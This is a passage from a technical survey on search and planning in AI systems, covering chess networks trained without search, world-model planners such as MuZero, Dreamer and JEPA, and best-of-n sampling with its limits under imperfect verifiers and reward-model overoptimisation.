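Chessformer learned by imitating a search. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this trains a network on the wrong targets and positions if it will later play without search.

Games played with search give a network that will play without it the wrong targets and the wrong positions to learn from. The targets are visit counts, which are only a rough guide to the move that gives a player without search the best chance of winning. The positions are ones reached by a player that could search. Such a player might start a sharp attack because it can calculate each step, while a network that copies the first moves of the attack may soon make a mistake and reach positions that the training games rarely contained.

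They therefore took the Chessformer network rated 2,374 and trained it further on games against itself, with no tree search. They scored each move by how much it improved the player's prospects:

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v(s) is the expected score of the player about to move, and v(s′) is the opponent's expected score after the move. If the player's expected score was 0.50 before the move and the opponent's is 0.40 after it, the player's has risen by 0.10 to 0.60, so training makes the move more probable.

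This kind of training can narrow a policy too far, because the network only learns about moves that it tries. In one run without any safeguard, a single four-move sequence from the starting position ended up with 99.9% of the probability. Miłosz and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this:

Σ π_base(a) log(π_base(a) / π(a))

π_base is the original policy and π the new one. The penalty becomes very large if the new policy almost abandons a move that the original rated highly. The original network learned from tree searches, so its probabilities already point to moves worth trying.

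After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version was 16.6 points above the original network, with a margin of error of 8.3. In a match against the original, it won 361 games, drew 318 and lost 321. It solved 94.7% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and found mate in four 81% of the time, up from 77%. Miłosz and colleagues warn that they tried many configurations and that the best one probably benefited from luck.

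The improvement came almost entirely from positions where the original network had nearly chosen the right move. In 71% of the puzzle positions it got wrong, it had ranked the right move second. Fine-tuning often moved such a solution to first place, but fixed none of the 390 positions in which the original network had given the solution a probability below 5%. This limit is natural because the method was designed to keep the network exploring moves it already rated highly.

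A separate experiment shows more clearly that the choice of training positions matters. Miłosz and colleagues trained the same original network on puzzle solutions alone. It then solved 96.8% of new puzzles, more than any self-play version, but its rating fell by 258 points. Training on a narrow set of positions can evidently weaken a network's play elsewhere. But puzzles are much less representative of chess than Leela's self-play games, so the experiment doesn't show that imitating those games does similar harm. The argument against imitation is plausible, but training based on it has so far closed only a small part of the gap to a player with search.

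### Positions unlike the training data

A search applies the rules to any position it is given, while a distilled network depends on what it learned from its examples. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) measured how much this dependence matters in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on the best moves in ChessBench, after removing every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. They let the network output any move, including illegal ones.

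| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 4 rooks and 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of the rules mostly generalizes to new positions, but its ability to choose good moves generalizes less well. The figure for shuffled starting positions probably overstates the decline, because an opening position usually has several good moves and the network may choose a different one than Stockfish does.

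Whole games give a better comparison. Against Stockfish on its second-lowest skill setting, the network was 214 points stronger in ordinary chess but 24 points weaker in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The network finished last in a tournament of Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king.

The network was rated 1,550 in ordinary chess and 1,571 in Chess960 against the human and automated opponents who happened to play it on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that humans also rely on familiar openings and so play worse when the starting position changes, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. This network is much weaker than the ChessBench network, which was rated 2,299, and none of these studies ran the same tests on the stronger network.

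### Evidence of look-ahead in the activations

A network could imitate a search by recognising many patterns or by carrying out part of the calculation itself. If it calculates step by step, extra layers might help even with the same number of parameters. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, and a 4-layer network did worse than a 2-layer one. These results are too uneven to show much about which method the networks use.

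The activation experiments give more direct evidence. Jenner and colleagues had already found that Leela's policy network uses information about the player's second move when it chooses the first. They also traced some of this information through one attention head, a component that passes information between squares. The head links the landing square of the second move to that of the first. When they cut that one link, the probability of the correct first move fell unusually sharply.

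But a network can find the right move internally and still play another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studied the same Leela network and read off the move it would choose after a given layer if the later layers contributed nothing. Playing these moves gave a rating of about 1,000 after 6 of the 15 layers and 1,117 after 12. The last three layers raised it to 2,268.

In some puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but lower by the final layer. In 87.3% of the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles collected, the solution involves a sacrifice, giving up material for a later gain. The network usually played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead was still present, and a classifier could predict the later move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

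The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To test this, they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors. But with the intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention did more than restore suppressed answers. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive play, so a network that plays more aggressively would probably solve more of them even if it had not already found the answers.

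In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output rates the position after the correct move above the one after the policy's move. This may help explain why Leela solved 95.9% of puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament when it chose moves by value, but only 88.6% when it followed its policy.

Miłosz and colleagues cite the network's errors on the forgotten puzzles as an example of the problem with copying visit counts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later reported that Leela's training search, when run on these puzzles, gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so copying those counts would have taught the right answer. More likely, such positions almost never came up in training, so the network applied a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games.

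### Tracing several candidate moves

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the calculation through the whole of the Chessformer network that Miłosz and colleagues later fine-tuned. For each layer, they trained a simpler substitute that describes the activations with a small number of "features". Many features have a recognisable chess meaning, such as the squares that a bishop can reach. They then suppressed features one by one and measured how much the probability of each move changed.

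In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate in one move by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8%, but gives 35.8% to a pawn capture that only checks the king. The features behind the mating move include support from White's bishop and the defensive reach of an enemy rook, both of which matter in the position. Lin and colleagues traced the mating move's lower percentage to features that put too much weight on defence around White's g2 pawn. As with the forgotten puzzles, these defensive features seem to compete with a correct tactical calculation.

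They also report that the features supporting different candidate moves form largely parallel pathways. This is consistent with a network that considers several moves at once, but it could also be consistent with separate pattern detectors that compete only at the output. The feature labels are also imperfect. One feature appears to detect a threat of immediate mate by the enemy queen, but the threat was present only 67% of the times the feature was active, and the feature was active for only 10% of such threats.

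### What would count as search inside a network

A chess transformer has no loop, but it updates all 64 squares at once, so it could follow several lines of play in parallel. This would count as search only if the network represented more than one candidate move and what follows from each, evaluated those outcomes, and chose by comparing the evaluations. A network may find the same move without doing any of this if it has learned that attacking two pieces at once usually wins material.

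Researchers could test whether a network is searching by using positions where two moves look equally good until a reply several moves later refutes one of them. If the network is searching, erasing that reply from its activations should make the refuted move attractive again. Writing a similar refutation into the line that follows the other move should make the other move less attractive. Both edits should work by changing the network's evaluation of the resulting positions, and they should also work in positions unlike the training data.

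The chess experiments cover only parts of this test. Cruz found signs of alternative lines, and Lin and colleagues found parallel pathways, but even these results don't show that the network evaluates the positions at the ends of several lines and chooses between the lines on that basis.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a recurrent agent for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent had no world model or search program, but it solved more levels when given extra steps to compute before its first move. Bush and colleagues later studied an agent of the same design and found that the ability to benefit from extra computation emerged in training at around the same time as its internal plans. A chess transformer can't take extra steps, because it makes one pass through the same layers whether the position contains a mate in one or a mate in ten. In the forgotten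 puzzles, Leela found the correct moves when a tree search around the network gave it more time.

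## Planning with a learned world model

The tree searches described so far depend on exact rules. A robot or a video game player doesn't have them, so it can plan only with a learned world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that runs AlphaZero's tree search inside a learned model.

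### How MuZero predicts

MuZero has three learned functions:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, h | The observations so far, such as images of the screen | A hidden state s₀ |
| Dynamics, g | A hidden state sₖ₋₁ and an action aₖ | The reward rₖ and the next hidden state sₖ |
| Prediction, f | A hidden state sₖ | Action probabilities pₖ and a value vₖ |

To choose an action, MuZero runs h once on what it has observed. The search then works much as it does in AlphaGo Zero, except that MuZero runs g to predict the next hidden state instead of applying the rules. It runs f to get the new node's priors and value. Video games award points during play, so the search also adds the predicted rewards to the values it sends back up the path.

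For training, MuZero takes a stretch of its recorded play and encodes the first observation with h. It then feeds the actions it really took into g, one at a time, for five steps. As in AlphaGo Zero, the target for the probabilities is the search's output, and in board games the target for the value is the final result. MuZero also learns to predict the reward it observed at each step. In video games, the target for the value is

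z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

Here u₁ to uₙ are the next n rewards, ν is the search's value estimate n steps later, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and ν is 10, then z is 1 + 0 + 1.62 + 7.29 = 9.91.

None of these targets requires the hidden state to hold enough information to redraw the screen. If the clouds in a game never affect the score, the model can leave them out, and it can represent two different screens by the same hidden state if they lead to the same rewards and choices. Earlier models that predicted every pixel used most of their capacity on such details. The search uses only rewards, values and probabilities, so predicting the picture correctly as well would not make the model more useful for search.

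A likely drawback is that the hidden state is tied to one objective. If the game started awarding points for clouds, MuZero's model might have kept no information about them.

### What MuZero achieved

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, although its network did less computation per position. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero's search with its learned model matched a search with the exact rules at 10 seconds a move, even though searches during training took only about 0.1 seconds.

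On 57 Atari video games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which was model-free. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the 57. A second version reran its search on games it had already played to get fresh training targets. With only 200 million frames of experience per game, its median score was 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent with the same amount.

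Search at run time mattered much less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it chose actions from its policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to reproduce the benefits of search during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, they also trained a version of the network with a standard model-free method and no search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

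### Planning during training and planning at run time

These results suggest that search helps MuZero mainly during training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested this on eight tasks: three maze and arcade games, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and the control of three simulated bodies. They switched search on separately for producing training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions after training. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the full MuZero.

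| Training targets | Actions during training | Actions after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| One-step look-ahead | Search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Full search | Search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full search | Search | Search | 100% |

Adding search during training raises the one-step version's median score by 43.6 points, and adding it at run time raises the score by another 9.7. Choosing actions by search during training helps because the agent plays better and so reaches situations it would otherwise rarely see. Run-time search was crucial in two exceptions, Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum.

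Searching only two steps deep during training produced reasonably strong policies, even in Sokoban and Go. Too much search could also hurt performance. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per action, far more than in training, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline.

Performance collapsed when MCTS was replaced with breadth-first search, which expands every action whether or not the policy favours it. This happened even when the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model, so model errors can't be the whole explanation. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to the value function, which had been trained on few of the situations that follow from unlikely actions and sometimes greatly overestimated their value. This problem need not arise in every system, since AlphaZero's and Leela's chess networks played better when they chose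 the legal move with the highest estimated value.

A good model did not make up for a policy and value function that failed to generalise. Agents trained on a few mazes did slightly better in new mazes when they searched with the exact simulator, but they still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

### Training a policy inside the model

If planning helps mostly during training, a system can use its world model only in training and act without search afterwards. Alver and Precup call this background planning. The Dreamer agents, for example, use the world model to generate imagined sequences of states, actions and rewards, and train a policy on them by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy chooses each action directly.

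Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a compact hidden state, but it also trains decoder networks to reconstruct the observation from that state (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested it on Minecraft, which randomly generates a new world for each game. Finding a diamond there takes an experienced human about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do it from scratch, without human examples or a designed sequence of easier tasks.

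DreamerV3 depended more on learning to reconstruct its observations than on learning to predict rewards and values. This seems to conflict with MuZero's success without reconstruction. Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction target to MuZero and found that doing so made the model slightly more accurate but hardly changed the agent's behaviour. The difference may be due to the rarity of rewards in Minecraft, which would give a model trained only on rewards little to learn from.

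DreamerV3 had to practise in the real game, but its successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from recordings. This matters for robots because a half-trained robot can be dangerous. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes three phases of training. First, the world model learned to predict video, given the player's mouse and keyboard actions where these were available. The researchers then added outputs that imitated the recorded actions and predicted rewards. Finally, they improved the policy by reinforcement learning on sequences that the model generated, starting from situations in the recordings.

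In the last phase of training, a penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 clearly outperformed OpenAI's earlier offline agent, VPT, using a hundredth of the data.

### Searching for actions at every step

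Alternatively, the system can use the world model to search at run time before acting, which engineers call model-predictive control. It looks for the best sequence of actions from its current state, carries out the first, observes the result and searches again. It needs no policy, so it can pursue a new goal without further training.

MCTS suits a choice among a limited number of moves, but a robot's movements vary continuously. Many systems therefore use the cross-entropy method. It starts with a broad probability distribution over action sequences and goes through these steps:

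1. Sample a set of action sequences from the distribution.
2. Predict with the world model where each sequence leads.
3. Keep the sequences that end closest to the goal.
4. Centre the distribution on their average, set its spread to match theirs, and return to step 1.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe the new state and start again.

Suppose a robot hand must move 6 cm to the right in two steps, and the first round samples five plans.

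| First step | Second step | Predicted position | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 1 cm | 5 cm | 1 cm |
| 3 cm | 4 cm | 7 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| −2 cm | 3 cm | 1 cm | 5 cm |
| 0 cm | −1 cm | −1 cm | 7 cm |

The method keeps the first two plans and draws the next samples around their average, 3.5 cm followed by 2.5 cm, which reaches the goal exactly. The hand then makes its first move. If it slips and travels only 3 cm, the next search starts from there and plans the remaining distance.

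In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used model-predictive control on real robot arms. They first trained a network to predict hidden parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video. The network predicts a learned summary of each hidden part instead of its pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the position of each blade of grass. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

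The researchers then froze the network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. It predicts the summary of the next frame from the robot's action and the preceding frames. To plan, the system compares the predicted summary with the summary of an image showing the goal.

V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It grasped unfamiliar objects and moved them to new places without a reward or any training on those tasks. However, it received subgoals, so it did not have to plan the whole task itself. It also needs a goal image, and *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many real tasks don't come with one.

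### How errors grow and how planners exploit them

A learned model is slightly wrong at every step. When it predicts several steps ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so the errors compound. Suppose each step adds 1 mm of error and makes the existing error 10% larger. The total is 6 mm after 5 steps, 98 mm after 25 and more than a metre after 50.

Search can also select a plan because the model is wrong about it, rather than because it would work. Suppose 1,000 plans would all leave an object 10 cm from its target, and the model's estimates of that distance have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm. On average, the plan that looks best will seem to leave the object about 0.3 cm from the target. With only 10 plans, that distance would be about 5 cm. Searching more plans in this example makes the chosen plan look better without moving the object any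 closer to the target.

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the impossible shortcuts that planners find in this way "wormholes". *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) traces part of the problem to scoring a plan only by its predicted final state, which leaves the steps in between unchecked. Its method infers the action that would cause each predicted change, then checks whether that action matches the one in the plan.

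Replanning after a few actions also limits the damage, because each new search starts from a real observation. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as a common but partial solution. Replanning corrects errors that have already occurred, but the next plan still relies on the same model.

Agents that train inside a model face similar risks, since reinforcement learning also favours actions that the model overrates. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the imitation policy probably helps by keeping the agent near situations that the recordings cover. Hafner and colleagues also reduced compounding error directly by slightly corrupting the past frames fed to the model when it generates a sequence. This makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

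### Planning through subgoals

Zhou and colleagues tried to shorten the chains of predictions by planning at two levels. The upper level of their system, ID-WM, takes a state and a vector of random noise and generates another state reachable within 25 time steps. Different noise vectors give different states, so ID-WM can plan a route by choosing noise vectors. It uses the cross-entropy method to find a sequence of five that leads to the goal, and the states they generate serve as subgoals. The lower level then uses an ordinary world model to search for actions that reach each subgoal. To prevent wormholes, the upper search penalises extreme noise vectors, which tend to produce unrealistic states.

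The paper claims relative gains in average success rate of 38.5% over policies and diffusion-based planners, which generate whole trajectories at once, and 135% over planning at a single level. The 38.5% gain is over an imitation policy, the strongest of the four alternatives in that group. The better of the two diffusion planners had an average success rate of only 31%.

| Simulated task | Imitation policy | Single-level planner | ID-WM |
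|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| Two rooms joined by a door | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| PushT, fixed goal | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| PushT, random goals | 21% | 21% | 77% |
| PushT with extra data, fixed goal | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| PushT with extra data, random goals | 15% | 10% | 100% |
| Average | 69% | 41% | 96% |

In PushT, the system pushes a T-shaped block into position, and the extra data are shifted and rotated copies of the recordings. The imitation policy scores the same as ID-WM in three of the six rows, and most of the difference comes from random goals. This supports the claim that planning helps with goals unlike those in the training data, but four of the six rows are versions of one task.

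The single-level planner took 17 seconds to reach a goal, compared with 53 for ID-WM, so Zhou and colleagues let it replan three times as often on PushT with random goals. Its success rate rose only from 21% to 28%, which suggests that compounding error limited it more than a lack of search did.

Tests using camera images show the effect of distance more clearly. The single-level planner in these tests was DINO-WM, which predicts features from a pretrained image network. ID-WM used the same model for its lower level, so the comparison isolates the effect of the upper level.

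| Distance to the PushT goal | DINO-WM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 16% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 0% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 26% |

Subgoals clearly help over longer distances, but ID-WM still fails on about three-quarters of the random goals when it works from images. All of these tests were in simulation.

### Making the search faster

The cross-entropy method is slow because it has to predict the outcome of many plans. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) speeds it up in two ways. First, its model predicts the state at the end of a plan from the current observation and the full list of actions, without predicting each intermediate state. With two rounds of 64 plans, each with five blocks of actions, this reduces the number of predictions from 645 to 133. Second, a learned policy proposes the initial plan, and the search explores only small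 changes to it.

On four simulated tasks, Fast-JEPA succeeded 96.5% of the time and took 10.9 milliseconds to plan. INTACT, the fastest earlier method in the comparison, reached 95.6% in 26.2 milliseconds, and a standard planner reached 82.4% in 730 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues also removed each component in turn, in a separate set of runs:

| Version | Success rate | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
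| Learned proposal and search | 96.3% | 10.8 ms |
| Learned proposal only | 93.8% | 5.5 ms |
| Search only | 68.2% | 5.3 ms |

Adding search to the proposal gains 2.5 percentage points, while adding the proposal to search gains about 28. GC-IDM, a learned policy with no search, reached 96.3% on the same tasks, so search gave no clear advantage over a good policy. GC-IDM's listed time of 142 milliseconds is much longer than Fast-JEPA's because it covers 25 separate decisions at about 6 milliseconds each, while Fast-JEPA plans 25 actions at once.

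The goals in these tasks are only 25 steps away, and Fast-JEPA carries out all 25 planned actions before it takes a new observation. Compounding error seems to matter little at this distance, because predicting every intermediate state took longer and gave almost the same success rate (96.1%).

The methods differed more when the goal or the surroundings changed during the task. Fast-JEPA succeeded 73.8% of the time, INTACT 56.3% and GC-IDM 13.8%. Zhang and colleagues designed this benchmark themselves. They compared results with and without search only on the original tasks, so it is unclear how much of Fast-JEPA's advantage under changing conditions comes from search.

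### LeCun's architecture and the dispute over language models

V-JEPA 2 and ID-WM develop a design that Yann LeCun, a co-author of both papers, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In this design, a perception module estimates the current state, an actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The agent can search for the lowest-cost sequence or respond directly through a learned policy. It can also distil the search into the policy.

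LeCun proposed stacking several JEPAs, with the higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. According to *VJEPA* (2026), his proposal is meant to support model-predictive control without reconstructing observations or explicitly modelling rewards. ID-WM's two levels follow the same general idea, but the upper one is a diffusion model.

LeCun argues that language models are a poor route to planning because text leaves out much of what people and animals learn about the physical world by watching and acting in it. A language model also produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, without a separate module that predicts the consequences of an action and scores them. LeCun also argues that errors accumulate as the text grows. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token answers would contain no error.

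Defenders of language models reply that the errors are not independent, because a model can notice and correct its own mistakes. They also argue that predicting text well requires a model of the situation the text describes. Their best-known evidence comes from a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they edited that internal board, its predicted moves changed to match.

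The Othello experiment shows that a network trained on sequences of symbols can learn a usable model of what produced them. But Othello is a small game in which the list of moves determines the board, whereas a written description of a robot's task leaves out most of the forces and positions. The tests of ID-WM and Fast-JEPA didn't include a language model, so they don't show that one would plan worse. The case for separate world models is strongest in physical control, where the consequences of an action are hard to put into words.

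## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Best-of-n sampling uses this variation for the simplest form of explicit search. A program draws n answers, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no tree or world model, and the answers do not influence each other. The ChessBench player also scored its options and took the best, but it could list every legal move. Nobody can list every possible answer to a maths problem, so the model's policy has to supply the options.

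The search can fail because none of the n answers is right, or because the program picks a wrong one. Coverage is the chance that at least one answer is right, and selection is the task of picking a right one.

### Coverage

If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, coverage is 40% for 10 answers and 99.4% for 100.

This formula holds for a single problem, but it overestimates coverage when p is an average over many problems. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the problems and no chance on the other half. The average p is again 0.05, but coverage can't exceed 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that differences in difficulty always push coverage below the formula's value.

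Coverage can still rise a long way. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Maths problems (MATH) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

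At the time, the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite scored 43%. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's check. A programmer with a new bug often has no such check. The MATH figure probably also includes lucky guesses, because the check covers only the final answer and Pythia-160M is a very small model.

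### Voting, scoring and testing

Majority voting returns the most common final answer. It needs no scorer, but it works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. Suppose the right answer is 17, and a model answers 17 in 20% of samples, 42 in 30%, and many different numbers in the rest. In 20 samples, 17 has a 98.8% chance of appearing at least once. But 42 becomes more likely to win the vote as the number of samples grows, so a vote over thousands of samples is almost never right, even though a single sample is right 20% of the time.

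As more answers are sampled, the accuracy of voting over a set of problems therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick find that the vote settles within a few dozen samples.

A learned scorer, a network trained to judge answers, can in principle pick out a right answer that appears only once. Brown and colleagues tested a scorer, a majority vote and a vote weighted by the scorer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems. As the number of answers per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The share of problems for which a method selected a right answer rose much less, from 40.50% to 41.41% for the method that improved most.

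Better scorers may be able to identify correct answers by their reasoning. When the researchers read 105 of the model's correct answers to easier maths problems, the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a large gain from a newer scorer on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles with both right and wrong answers among 32 samples, majority voting chose wrongly 24.7% of the time and the scorer 3.1%. However, simple arithmetic can check a Countdown answer exactly, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that have no such check.

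An exact test removes the selection problem. A proof checker, for example, accepts a formal proof only if it is valid, so the system can solve every problem for which it samples a valid proof. Unit tests are not exact because they run a program on only some of the possible inputs.

### The limit set by wrong acceptances

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

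p / (p + f(1 − p))

If 5% of sampled answers are right (p = 0.05) and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05), the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.05 / 0.0975, or about 51%. Drawing more answers leaves this share unchanged, because accepted right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion. The share depends heavily on how hard the problem is. With the same checker, it is 95% when p is 0.5, but only 17% when p is 0.01. To reach 95% at p = 0.05, the checker could accept only about one in 360 wrong answers.

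In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests, then judged them with a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to return the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

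Weaker models produced a larger share of these false positives. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first try. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they counted computation as free. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

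Rejecting a right answer usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one, since the program can draw another. Running the same checker several times does not reliably help. If a checker accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three independent checks accepts it 65% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an exact condition under which more checks make the result worse. Combining different checkers is more promising. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites 2025 work in which several weak checkers together closed part of the gap between coverage and selection.

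### Selection by recent models

Newer models are much better judges, but the gap remains. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studied agents that complete computer tasks by typing commands. The study drew 32 attempts per task from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and had several models score each attempt from its transcript.

| Who chooses | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
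| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B, a version trained for such tasks | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2, a much stronger model | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

Even the small model gained 14 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by choosing among its own attempts, though it judged them leniently. On one task, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded. Running their own tests might have helped the judges, but none of them did.

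GLM-5.2, the strong judge, solves 62.3% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks in a single attempt, more than even a perfect judge could get by choosing among Qwen's 32 attempts. This makes its result as a judge look less useful, since anyone who can run GLM-5.2 would do better to give it the task directly.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) describes a similar effect in questions about videos. The more accurately a verifier could answer the questions alone, the less the candidates added to its accuracy. Some of the benefit credited to a strong verifier therefore comes from the verifier solving the problem itself. The gap between coverage and majority voting did not predict how much selection would help.

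### How n measures optimisation pressure

When the score is a number rather than pass or fail, a larger n selects more strongly for high scores. Researchers often measure the strength of this selection by the KL divergence between the distributions of selected answers and base model answers.

To calculate it, rank the base model's answers by score, and let u be the share that score no higher than a given answer. A single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so

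divergence = ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.84 nats at n = 16 (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. The pressure grows slowly because each additional nat requires almost three times as many answers.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. The bound is close when the model rarely repeats an answer. If a model has two equally likely answers, selection almost always returns the better one as n grows, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. They also showed that the selected answer outscores a fresh one from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

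### When a higher score means a worse answer

In many tasks the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how answer quality changes as selection by such a model becomes stronger. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaced them. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then selected answers with a proxy and measured their true quality with the gold model.

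True quality rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The gain in true quality closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

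The decline can be gradual. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 near n = 147 and drops to 0.66 at n = 60,000. In this example, sixteen answers would give most of the benefit with little risk.

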